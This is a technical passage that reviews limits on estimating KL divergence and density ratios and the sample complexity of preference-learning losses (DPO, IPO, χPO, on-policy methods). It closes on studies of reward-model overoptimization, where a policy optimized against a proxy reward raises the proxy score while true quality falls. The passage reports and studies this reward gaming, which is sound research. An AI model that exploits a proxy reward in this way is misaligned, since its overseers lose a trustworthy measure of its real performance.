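In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on lower bounds for KL(P ‖ Q) estimated from samples. Let B be any procedure that takes N samples from Q and returns a lower bound on KL(P ‖ Q). B may also use the exact P. Suppose B is distribution-free, meaning that its bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q. Then, whatever the true Q is, B returns at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

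A thousand samples can thus certify about 6.9 nats and 100,000 samples about 11.5. Certifying 20 nats would take 485 million.

The proof compares Q with a mixture Q′ that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. No response is more than N times as likely under P as under Q′, so KL(P ‖ Q′) is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, N samples from Q′ all come from Q, in which case they are indistinguishable from samples of Q. So if B exceeded ln N on samples from Q with probability above 4δ, it would exceed ln N on samples from Q′ with probability above δ, which would break the guarantee for P and Q′.

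In the example, if none of 1,000 rejected responses is A, one can say with 95% confidence that A makes up less than 0.3% of rejected responses, so the KL is at least 5.8 nats. But one cannot tell from the samples whether A's true share is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

McAllester and Stratos proved a looser limit for mutual information when neither distribution is known. With probability at least 96%, a lower bound that is valid 99% of the time is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, or 28 nats for N = 100,000 samples.

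They also found a mistake in the sample complexity theorem of Belghazi and colleagues. The proof applies a standard inequality for bounded variables to e^T but uses the range of T instead of the range of e^T. With the correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the limit on the critic's outputs. A critic that can represent a KL of 10 nats needs outputs spanning at least 10, so the requirement includes a very large factor even though its dependence on the error and the number of parameters looks modest.

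Estimates that are not guaranteed to be lower bounds can exceed ln N. McAllester and Stratos trained several estimators on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, with 128 samples per step for 3,000 steps. When the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, the DV estimate was 62.0, well above both ln 128 (4.85) and ln 384,000 (12.9), the log of the total number of samples. However, they tuned each estimator against the true value, and they describe DV and the general formula as highly unstable when the information is large. An estimate of 62 nats obtained this way may be roughly right, but no one could rely on it as a lower bound.

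### The log K ceiling

InfoNCE avoids the variance by comparing the critic's score for one real sample with its average over K candidates, the real one included:

E[log(e^f(y₁) / average of e^f(y₁), …, e^f(y_K))].

Here y₁ comes from P, the other K − 1 candidates come from Q, and f is the critic. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that this expression is a lower bound. The proof starts from the general formula and lets the critic depend on all K candidates by dividing e^f by its average over them. In the formula's second term, every candidate comes from Q and the K ratios always sum to K, so each ratio has an expected value of exactly 1, which cancels a constant in the first term. This leaves the expression above, without the average that made the general formula so variable.

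The estimate can never exceed log K, because the average in the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator. In the example, with 64 candidates and a perfect critic, the estimate is ln 64, or 4.16 nats, in 99.7% of draws. The variance is almost zero, but the estimate is 5.84 nats too low.

Raising K until log K matches the true KL is still not enough. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a tighter limit. In nats, InfoNCE is at most

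KL − ln(1 + (e^KL − 1)/K).

When the true KL is 10 nats and there are K = 22,026 candidates, the limit is 9.31 nats. Raising the limit to within 0.1 nats of the true KL requires at least 209,000 candidates. For the earlier 90-against-10 example with K = 2, the limit is 0.534 nats, close to the 0.514 nats that DPO reaches as a two-candidate bound.

### Simulations with Gaussian variables

Correlated Gaussians are the usual test because their mutual information has an exact formula. Poole and colleagues used two 20-dimensional variables, raised the correlation in steps during training, and trained a critic on batches of 64. In a harder version, they passed one variable through a random linear map and cubed the result, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The general formula gave noisy estimates, and InfoNCE leveled off at the log of the batch size. They repeated the comparison with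 the known optimal critic to exclude errors from training. With that critic, the general formula was unbiased but still very noisy at high mutual information, and the bias of InfoNCE grew linearly.

Song and Ermon ran the Gaussian task with the same batch size, and they published figures. Their clipped estimate, described below, limits how much any one sample can add to the DV formula's second term.

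| Estimate | Bias at 2, 6 and 10 nats | Variance at 2, 6 and 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.25, 2.31, 5.89 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.00 |
| General formula | 0.12, 0.75, 2.97 | 0.06, 1.36, 99.0 |
| DV formula, critic trained as a classifier | 0.15, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.05, 0.36, 1.54 |
| The same, with strong clipping (τ = 1) | 0.15, 0.32, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.34 |

The 99.0 is best read as an order of magnitude, because the same table lists a mean squared error of 28.4 for that case, and mean squared error cannot be smaller than variance. In theory the variance should be far larger. For these Gaussians, the variance of R is e^(2·KL) − 1, or about 485 million at 10 nats, and averaging over every mismatched pair in a batch of 64 would still leave a variance of more than 100,000. The simulated variance is much smaller, partly because the trained critic is imperfect and partly because the pairs responsible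 for most of the variance are so rare that they never occur in the simulation.

The variance in the DV row is 1.54 at 10 nats, so a DV estimate need not fluctuate wildly at the sample sizes people use. The critic in that row was trained with a logistic classification loss of the Jensen–Shannon type, the same family as BCO and DPO. Poole and colleagues likewise found that training the critic this way estimates log R as accurately as training on the general formula, with lower variance.

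For training a model, the gradient matters more than the estimate. Poole and colleagues made one variable the output of an adjustable encoder applied to the other, and compared each bound's gradient with the exact gradient of the mutual information. Bounds close to InfoNCE had more accurate gradients when the batch size and mutual information were small, and bounds close to the general formula did better when both were large. Ordinary preference data, with few candidates and a small divergence, is most like the first case, in which the more biased estimator had the better gradient.

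The simulation by Lv and colleagues is the closest to DPO in one respect, as it uses a single negative sample. It has two one-dimensional Gaussian variables with adjustable correlation. They trained a three-layer network on a DV objective and on a Jensen–Shannon objective, and measured the variance of the gradients of the first layer's weights. The Jensen–Shannon gradients varied much less, although the resulting estimates of mutual information were not consistently more accurate. (They plot the variances without giving figures.)

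The exponential theorem is unlikely to explain this result, because two such variables share less than 2 nats of mutual information even at a correlation of 0.99. A simpler explanation is that, with one negative sample, the DV objective is the difference between two critic values, so every pair has full weight in the gradient, whereas the Jensen–Shannon objective, like DPO, gives little weight to pairs already well separated. Taken at face value, the simulation therefore counts in favor of DPO's loss, though Lv and colleagues present it as a reason to replace DPO.

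These experiments reveal little about overfitting because they draw fresh samples at every step, which Poole and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own work. Preference training uses a fixed set of pairs, so its errors can be larger than those in the table.

### Errors in the density ratio

The policy depends on the density ratio, so limits on estimating the ratio would be more directly relevant. *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the error that apply to any f-divergence the loss estimates. In the notation used here, the error of order s is the s-th root of the average of |R̂ − R|^s over Q, where R̂ is the estimate. Order 1 is the mean absolute error and order 2 is the root mean square error.

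The setting is a bounded region of d-dimensional space with d ≥ 3. Two assumptions limit how quickly things change from place to place. The log ratio is bi-Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving a distance t changes log R by at most L·t and at least t/L. The estimate R̂ is Lipschitz, with slope at most M. For large N the lower bound on the expected error is then approximately

N^(−1/d) × (e^((s−1)·KL/s − 1)/L − M × width of the region).

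The argument concerns an idealized loss whose minimizer equals the true ratio at every sampled point. Errors elsewhere depend on the distance to the nearest sample, which shrinks like N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 32 times in five dimensions and about 10^15 times in fifty. The factor that is exponential in the KL divergence is absent for s = 1. For s = 2 it is e^(KL/2), which grows about 90-fold as the KL divergence rises from 1 nat to 10.

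The paper's summary theorem uses the divergence of the denominator's distribution from the numerator's, here KL(Q ‖ P), but its proof gives KL(P ‖ Q), which is the correct direction. If rejected responses are evenly split between A and B, and A almost never occurs among the chosen ones, KL(Q ‖ P) can be arbitrarily large while R never exceeds 2. A large KL(Q ‖ P) therefore does not make large errors in R inevitable.

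The lower bound has worse problems, since no density ratio in three or more dimensions satisfies the bi-Lipschitz assumption. A cube of side 1 can hold n³ points at a spacing of 1/n. Any two of their values of log R would have to differ by at least 1/(L·n), so together the values would span about n²/L. This span grows without limit as n increases, but the other half of the assumption limits the variation of log R over the cube to L.

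Even if a weaker assumption could replace it, the subtracted term is too large. An estimate that matches R at more and more points must be able to rise from R's lowest value, which is at most 1, to its highest value, R_max. The subtracted term is therefore at least R_max − 1, while the first term is at most R_max/e. The bound is negative, and therefore vacuous, whenever the KL is above 0.46 nats.

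Kitazawa's simulations do not depend on the proof. He generated 100 five-dimensional datasets with KL divergences of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 nats and estimated the ratio with two losses, one based on KL and one on another f-divergence. Under both losses, errors of order 2 and 3 rose steeply with the KL, while the mean absolute error (order 1) rose only mildly. In a second set of simulations, which held the KL at 3 nats and used 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, errors of all three orders increased with dimension.

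The steep curves in the first pattern would appear even if the relative error were constant. The average of R over Q is always 1, but its root mean square is at least e^(KL/2), by the same inequality as in Song and Ermon's proof. If an estimate is wrong by 10% everywhere, its mean absolute error stays at 0.1 as the divergence increases, while its root mean square error grows exponentially.

That matters for preference training because the implicit reward is a logarithm. An error of 10% in R is an error of about 0.1 in log R, whether R is 2 or 20,000. Neither the bound nor the simulations show that errors in log R grow exponentially. The effect of dimension is a more serious concern, though it is unclear what the dimension of a language model's responses would be. A response has hundreds of tokens, but only a few features may distinguish good answers from bad ones.

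### Distributions that are far apart

Errors in log R become large when the two distributions barely overlap. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) studies ratio estimates from classifiers trained with the logistic loss, which BCO also uses. It reports that the method usually works when the KL is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that.

In the simplest demonstration by Rhodes and colleagues, P and Q are one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations of 10^−6 and 1. The classifier has the correct form and a single unknown parameter, which they fit by grid search. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the value that minimized the loss was still far from the true one, and neither a poor model nor poor optimization can explain the error. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples rose exponentially.

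If the two Gaussians share a center, their KL is 13.3 nats, so failure can begin well below 20. Almost all samples from P lie within four of P's standard deviations of the center, while the nearest of 10,000 samples from Q typically lies about 125 of those standard deviations away. A classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere in the gap and still label every sample correctly. The loss is nearly flat there, so small random variations in the samples determine the estimated ratio.

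This simulation has the clearest implications for language models, because developers use its loss and large divergences are easy to reach with text. The KL of a sequence sums over its tokens, so an average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens. However, the simulation leaves out how developers run preference training. They start from a reference policy and stop after a pass or two over the data, usually well before reaching the minimum of the training loss. The size of the implicit reward then depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps.

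### Remedies

Song and Ermon's remedy is clipping. In the second term of the DV formula they replace e^T with e^τ wherever it is larger and with e^(−τ) wherever it is smaller. In the 90-against-10 example, with ten rejected samples, a perfect critic and τ = 1, this cuts the standard deviation from 1.23 nats to 0.36. The average estimate is 2.33 nats with or without clipping, against a true value of 1.758. More data removes the bias of the unclipped estimate, but the clipped one would still be 0.51 nats too high with unlimited data, and it is no longer a lower bound. (Their bound on the variance of the clipped average, (e^τ − e^(−τ))/4n, is missing a square on the numerator. At τ = 5 the correct bound is about 150 times larger.)

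Poole and colleagues offer a compromise between InfoNCE and the general formula, with a parameter α that raises the ceiling from log K to log(K/α). With 64 candidates and α = 0.01, the ceiling is 8.8 nats. That setting gave their best estimates on the harder Gaussian task, but raising the ceiling also raises the variance.

The method of Rhodes and colleagues builds a chain of intermediate datasets between P and Q, trains a classifier to tell each dataset from the next, and multiplies the estimated ratios. Each step is a hard classification problem, so its loss is informative. With the same 10,000 samples as before, the result nearly matched the true ratio, and the method also gave accurate estimates of mutual information above 30 nats. However, users have to choose the number of steps and their spacing, and each classifier learns from its own part of the chain but must then score responses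 from all of it. Intermediate datasets are also awkward to build for text. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues replace more and more of one sample with the corresponding part of another, which for a refusal and a compliant answer would produce text that starts as one and finishes as the other.

Anchored InfoNCE, from Ryu and colleagues, is the most recent of these methods. In ordinary InfoNCE, multiplying all the critic's ratios by a constant doesn't change the loss, so the critic learns R only up to a constant factor. The anchored version sets the scale by adding an option with a fixed score to the classifier, namely that none of the K candidates is real. The KL estimate is then the average of log R̂ over samples from P, and it isn't limited to log K.

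Ryu and colleagues tested the anchored estimate on Gaussians, images of digits and embeddings of film reviews, with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information (1.4 to 6.9 nats) and batches of 64. It followed the true values more closely than any alternative. The version with a single candidate, which is the plain logistic loss, did about as well on Gaussians but worse on images and text. The anchored estimate is not a lower bound, though, and the largest divergence tested was about half the one at which the classifier of Rhodes and colleagues had already failed.

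McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. Mutual information is the entropy of one variable minus its entropy given the other, and each entropy can be estimated by the cross-entropy of a fitted model, which is the ordinary training loss of a language model. That loss is an average of log probabilities with no exponential in it, so its error shrinks like N^(−1/2) even when the entropy is large. On the 128-dimensional Gaussians, this method gave 104.2 nats when the true value was 106.3, and 18.4 when the true value was also 18.4.

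They also applied it to text, and estimated 120 bits (83 nats) for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits (38 nats) for pairs of translated sentences. Both estimates are far above ln N, which is only 11 to 12 nats for the 68,348 and 160,239 training pairs used. Each estimate is the difference between two cross-entropies that are both too high by an unknown amount, so it can be wrong in either direction. For shuffled pairs, which should share almost no information, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. True mutual information can't be negative, but these errors are small compared with 120 bits.

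Using the same idea to compare chosen and rejected responses would be riskier. One would fit a language model to each set and average the log ratio of their probabilities over the chosen responses. The model fitted to rejected responses would have to score text that was rare or absent in its training data, but in the mutual information estimate, both models score the kind of data they were trained on.

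### Values and rankings

The theorems are about the worst case. Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with variance 1 whose means are 4.47 apart, which makes the KL 10 nats. A statistician who knows that both are Gaussians with variance 1 only has to estimate the two means, and 1,000 samples from each distribution give the KL to within about 0.2 nats. The general formula, with a perfect critic and the same number of samples, has a variance of about 485,000. Pretraining also gives a language model prior knowledge, which may let it do better than the worst case, but nobody has shown how to state that knowledge as an assumption that implies a better bound.

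The theorems of Song and Ermon and of McAllester and Stratos also concern the value of the divergence, which a developer doesn't need. In Song and Ermon's theorem, all the variance comes from estimating a single number, the average of e^T over Q. Changing that number shifts every score equally, so the ranking of responses stays the same. In the opening example, ten pairs are enough to show that A is better than the alternatives, but even a million pairs leave the KL uncertain by about 0.15 nats. Ranking is easiest when the distributions are far apart, which is also when estimates of the ratio are worst.

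There is some evidence that better divergence estimates do not lead to better models. Ryu and colleagues trained image networks on the CIFAR-100 dataset without labels, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting features. Accuracy was 65.98% with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the anchored version, although the anchored version is a much better estimator. With the single-candidate logistic loss it was 61.69%, so the number of candidates mattered more than the bias. Song and Ermon tested critic-based estimates on pairs of independent images, which should contain twice the information of one image. Once much of each image was visible, the estimates hardly rose when the second image was added. They suggest that the success of such objectives may have little to do with mutual information.

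A correct ranking is still not enough to determine the policy, which also depends on the size of the estimated ratios.

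## Proofs about how much preference data is needed

Preference learning has an exponential sample requirement that comes from the labels and does not depend on the DV bound or any other divergence estimate. When annotators almost always agree on which response is better, each new comparison provides very little information about how much better it is.

### What one comparison reveals

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many times, and the log odds that they prefer A are m. This is the margin that DPO should learn for the pair. Fisher information measures how much a single observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For one comparison, it is σ(m)σ(−m), which is ¼ when m = 0 and close to e^(−m) when m is large. An estimate of m from n comparisons has a standard error of about 1/√(n σ(m)σ(−m)), so the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows like e^m.

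| Odds that annotators prefer A | Margin m | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that one comparison favors A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.090 | about 1,100 | 90% |
| 81 to 1 | 4.39 | 0.012 | about 8,300 | 98.8% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.001 | about 100,000 | 99.9% |

Identifying the better response takes fewer comparisons when annotators prefer it by a wider margin. If they prefer it 9 to 1, a majority of three comparisons is right 97% of the time, and at 1,000 to 1 a single comparison is enough for almost any purpose. But if they prefer it only 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 comparisons to identify it with 95% confidence. The upper bound in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) scales the same way, with one over the square of the gap in preference probability.

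The calculation treats one pair in isolation. A network pools information across similar pairs, so it needs far fewer labels per pair, but the factor e^m remains if all the pairs have equally lopsided labels.

An imprecise margin does not necessarily do much harm to the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected shortfall in reward into a part due to a wrong preference model, a part proportional to the variance of the estimated parameters, and a smaller remainder. Variance therefore affects the quality of the policy, but the formula weights it by how sharply expected reward curves as the parameters change, and that curvature is close to zero for a well-separated pair. At odds of 81 to 1 and β = 0.1, a policy with only half the right margin still prefers A by e^22 to 1 if the reference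 policy is evenly split. The exponential data requirement therefore matters mainly when a developer needs the ratio itself, for instance to keep the policy near the reference, or when the network extends the ratio to responses that nobody compared.

### Nearly certain preferences

In most datasets each pair has one label, so the observed preference is always 100% and the reward gap that best fits that pair alone is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty then has no effect. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), so an infinite reward gap between the preferred response A and the rejected response B gives B a probability of zero for every β. This can easily happen by chance even with several labels per pair. If annotators prefer A 80% of the time, three comparisons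 will all favor A 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues suspect that RLHF suffers less because developers regularize the separate reward model, which then underfits and keeps its rewards finite.

Their remedy starts from a more general objective, which maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual KL penalty. Here p is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to a comparison response, and Ψ is any increasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the log odds for Ψ gives DPO and RLHF. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1 and so cannot overwhelm the penalty. The resulting loss is (m − ½)² for each labeled pair. (The form (m − 1)² given earlier is the same loss with β doubled.)

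If annotators prefer A to B with probability p, the average IPO loss is p(m − ½)² + (1 − p)(m + ½)², which is smallest at m = p − ½. When A always wins and the reference policy is evenly split, IPO gives A a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at both values of β.

IPO's margin also takes few comparisons to estimate. A standard error of 0.1 never requires more than 25, because the target is a probability rather than the log odds. IPO therefore avoids the exponential data requirement of estimating log odds, but its margin barely distinguishes between large odds. The margin is 0.488 at odds of 81 to 1 and 0.499 at odds of 1,000 to 1.

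Azar and colleagues tested the theory on toy problems with three responses and one observation of each pair. When one response won both its comparisons, DPO learned to always choose it at every value of β, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. Their four-response example is less convincing. They report that DPO favors a response that beats one rival 99% of the time, whereas IPO favors one that beats every rival 75% of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry scores that minimize DPO's loss rank responses by total wins, as IPO's do, so both losses should favor the response that beats every rival.

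### Bounds that depend on curvature

An upper bound on error guarantees that a method does at least that well, and a lower bound means that no method of a given kind can do better in the worst case. A poor upper bound for DPO may only mean that nobody has found a better proof.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves an upper bound on the KL divergence between the trained policy and a benchmark, the policy that minimizes the loss on every pair given unlimited labels. The bound covers DPO, IPO and several related methods. Its leading term grows like √(Cε/c), where C measures how poorly the data covers the benchmark's responses, ε is the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum, and c is the curvature of the loss. Since ε typically shrinks like n^(−1/2), the leading term shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the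 data.

For DPO, the curvature with respect to the margin is σ(m)σ(−m), which is the Fisher information again. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues measured both at the end of training on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with a 770-million-parameter model. DPO's average margin had reached 7.3 and its curvature had fallen to 0.00066, about 3,000 times less than that of the squared loss, which makes the leading term about 55 times larger. (The theorem actually uses curvature with respect to the log ratio, which brings in a factor of β² and widens the gap another 25 times.)

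These measurements fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Agarwal and colleagues took them after the quality of the DPO model had already collapsed, and a logistic loss has low curvature whenever margins are large. The proof also has a second term with a factor exponential in the range of the log ratios, which remains even with the squared loss. The benchmark also depends on the loss, so a better bound for IPO guarantees closeness to a different policy.

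### Responses that the data does not cover

These results assume that the relevant responses appear in the data. If they don't, more labels don't help. Suppose every pair compares A with B, and the policy can also produce C. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between A and B, so a policy that produces C 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that produces it 99% of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even with unlimited data, the learned preference is arbitrary wherever the data-collecting policy has probability zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that both DPO and IPO can fail when the data covers only some of the possible responses, so IPO's better curvature does not help with missing responses.

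Most cases are less extreme, with responses that are rare in the data but not absent. The usual measure of coverage is

C_π = E_π[π/π_ref],

which is 1 when the policy equals the reference and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference rarely produces. Suppose an estimated reward has a root mean square error of ε on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean absolute error on the policy's own responses is at most √C_π × ε. So C_π limits how much worse the reward estimate can get as the policy moves away from the data.

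KL is a poor substitute for C_π. If a policy moves 5% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, the KL divergence is only 0.49 nats, but C_π is about 2,500. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies, while the possible error depends on the ratio itself.

### χ²-preference optimization

Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. In their version it is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, which equals (C_π − 1)/2, so the penalty acts directly on coverage. Repeating the derivation of DPO with the new penalty gives

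r = βφ(π/π_ref) + a constant for each prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO has φ(z) = log z. The new loss, χPO, uses a different φ and clips the margin to between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the range of the true reward, but is otherwise the same as the DPO loss. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can make a probability exactly zero, in which case the derivation no longer holds.

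DPO can raise a response's probability by a factor as large as e^(R_max/β), while χPO can raise it by a factor at most on the order of 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21, respectively.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four responses. A safe response has a reward of ½ and a probability of ½ under the reference policy. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner does not know which is which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0.

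With 1,000 pairs, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner can only guess their rewards. If it guesses wrong, DPO at β = 0.05 puts 96% of its probability on the worthless rare response and 4% on the safe one. With the same wrong rewards, χPO puts 0.5% on the worthless response and 99.5% on the safe one. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the best one, which is an example of likelihood displacement caused by poor coverage.

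A larger β would protect DPO here, but it would also slow learning on prompts where the better response is only slightly better. Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of prompt to prove a lower bound on DPO's loss of reward that holds for every β. With a fixed probability, the loss is at least on the order of 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Halving 1/log n requires squaring n, the number of pairs. The bound also applies if developers add a supervised term that rewards imitating the reference policy. However, the guaranteed loss is small, at 0.006 for a thousand pairs and 0.003 for a million, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

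The main theorem is an upper bound for χPO. For a suitable β, the policy's expected reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most the order of

V_max e^(2R_max) √(C_π* log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V_max limits the size of the margins, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Only the coverage of π* appears, so χPO competes with every policy that the data covers well. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

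The theorem's best β depends on C_π*, which nobody knows in advance, and without it the guarantee scales with C_π* instead of √C_π*. Because of the factor e^(2R_max), raising R_max by 1 multiplies the number of pairs required by about 55. The Fisher calculation for a single pair gives a factor of only about 2.7, so the bound is probably loose, but changing the penalty does not make uninformative labels more informative. The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which may be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that even when the data covers the best policy well, every algorithm has a constant error on some problem, however large n is.

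They tested χPO on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 training pairs. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with reference summaries for 512 posts. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| Method | β | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | 0.05 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
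| χPO | 0.005 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |
| DPO | 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At their best settings, χPO does no better than DPO, within the error. χPO tolerates a small β and long training better, though at β = 0.05 it still loses eight points between the second and fourth epochs. The same β also means a stronger penalty under χPO, so the table does not compare the two methods at equal regularization. Because density ratios made training unstable, Huang and colleagues replaced z in the link function with a clipped power of z, choosing the exponent and the weight of the KL term by a small search. The exponent was ¼ in five of the six settings and 1, the value in the theorem, only at β = 0.05 with two epochs. They say that smaller exponents have a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but they do not write out the proof. So the experiment supports a heavier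 penalty on large ratios better than it supports the particular formula.

### Lower bounds for a fixed dataset

If the reference policy produces a good response only once in 22,026 samples, a learner needs about that many samples to see it at all, by the same counting that leads to the ln N limit on certified divergences. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier proofs of this kind, which apply to any learner that starts from the reference policy, even one that collects new data as it goes.

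Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the error can fall after that. For any method that learns from n labeled pairs sampled from the reference policy, the worst-case KL divergence between the target policy and the learned one is at least of the order of C/n, where C is a coverage coefficient based on the features of the responses. C can be as large as e^R, where R limits how far the target's parameters lie from the reference policy's. The 1/n rate is standard for a parametric model, but learning is slow because the factor C multiplies the data needed at every level of precision.

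### Collecting new comparisons

The bound C/n applies only if the data is fixed. In on-policy DPO, developers repeatedly sample pairs from the current policy, collect labels and retrain. Training on the first batch moves the policy toward the target, so good responses become less rare and the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, this procedure needs at most the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε) comparisons to reduce the parameter error to ε, whereas any method with fixed data needs at least on the order of C/ε².

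With R = 10, C = 22,026 and ε = 0.1, those formulas give about 100,000 comparisons for on-policy DPO and 2.2 million for fixed data. But the upper bound also has a constant of at least 2,800, so it proves a saving only when ε is much smaller. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that a linear model of the features can represent the target policy, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

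Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes C and needs only two rounds. It draws half of its responses from a distribution designed in advance to be as informative as possible, so it does not rely on the policy to produce rare responses. Designing that distribution requires optimizing over all possible responses to each prompt, which is not feasible for text.

On-policy data can also reduce the number of comparisons needed when labels are lopsided. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the need for so many comparisons to pairing good responses with weak ones. A response with a reward of 7 beats one with a reward of 0 in 99.91% of comparisons, and a response with a reward of 8 does so in 99.97%, so it takes thousands of comparisons to detect the difference. When the two good responses are compared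 directly, the better one wins 73% of the time.

If one response is preferred to another at odds of 1,000 to 1, estimating the margin (the log-odds) directly with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 comparisons. If two intermediate responses split the gap into three steps of 10 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model lets one add the three margins, and about 11,000 comparisons are enough in total. With steps of this size, the number of comparisons needed for a margin m grows like m² instead of e^m. Rhodes and colleagues use intermediate datasets to get the same effect.

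Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, samples one response from the current policy and the other from an earlier version that it updates at intervals. They prove an upper bound that grows like R_max^7, the first for online preference learning that is polynomial in the reward range. R_max^7 is smaller than the e^(4R_max) in χPO's bound at any range, but it is smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 22, which corresponds to odds of more than two billion to one. For the proof, they assume that preference probabilities are linear in known features.

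Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model support the explanation more strongly than they support the algorithm. They ran three rounds of ordinary DPO, sampling either both responses from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the initial model. The win rates against the initial model were similar, 91.2% and 89.4%, but the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts the paper's main results.) A model can beat a weak opponent nearly every time and still have a lot of room to improve. SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for on-policy DPO.

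### Predictions

None of these theorems predicts how a particular model's quality will change during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much a lower loss raises expected reward. The mathematics suggests patterns to look for, but each could have another cause.

| Prediction | Basis | Rival explanation | Observation that would count against it |
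|---|---|---|---|
| Loss values stop tracking quality once pairs are separated | Saturation and low Fisher information | The model has memorized the training pairs | Loss on new pairs keeps tracking quality at margins well above 4 |
| Quality falls as the policy leaves the region that the data covers | Proofs for DPO and IPO on constructed problems | Long training damages the model even on covered responses | Quality falls just as much when new pairs come from the current policy |
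| More data helps slowly | Lower bound of order C/n for fixed data | Labels are noisy, or new pairs repeat old ones | Improvement per added pair does not depend on coverage or margin size |
| Losses with unbounded exponential terms train less steadily | Analogy with the variance of DV estimates | Their gradients are larger, so the learning rate is too high | The difference disappears when gradient sizes match |
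| Widely separated safety pairs teach the ranking quickly but the ratio poorly | Fisher information for a single pair | The model already knew how to refuse, or learned a stock phrase | Models trained on different samples of pairs agree closely on the size of the margins |

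## Training experiments on overoptimization

To test predictions about quality, researchers need a measure of quality that is separate from the reward they train on. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Later researchers have copied this design.

The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

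They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning does change them. With d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref), the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d), reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

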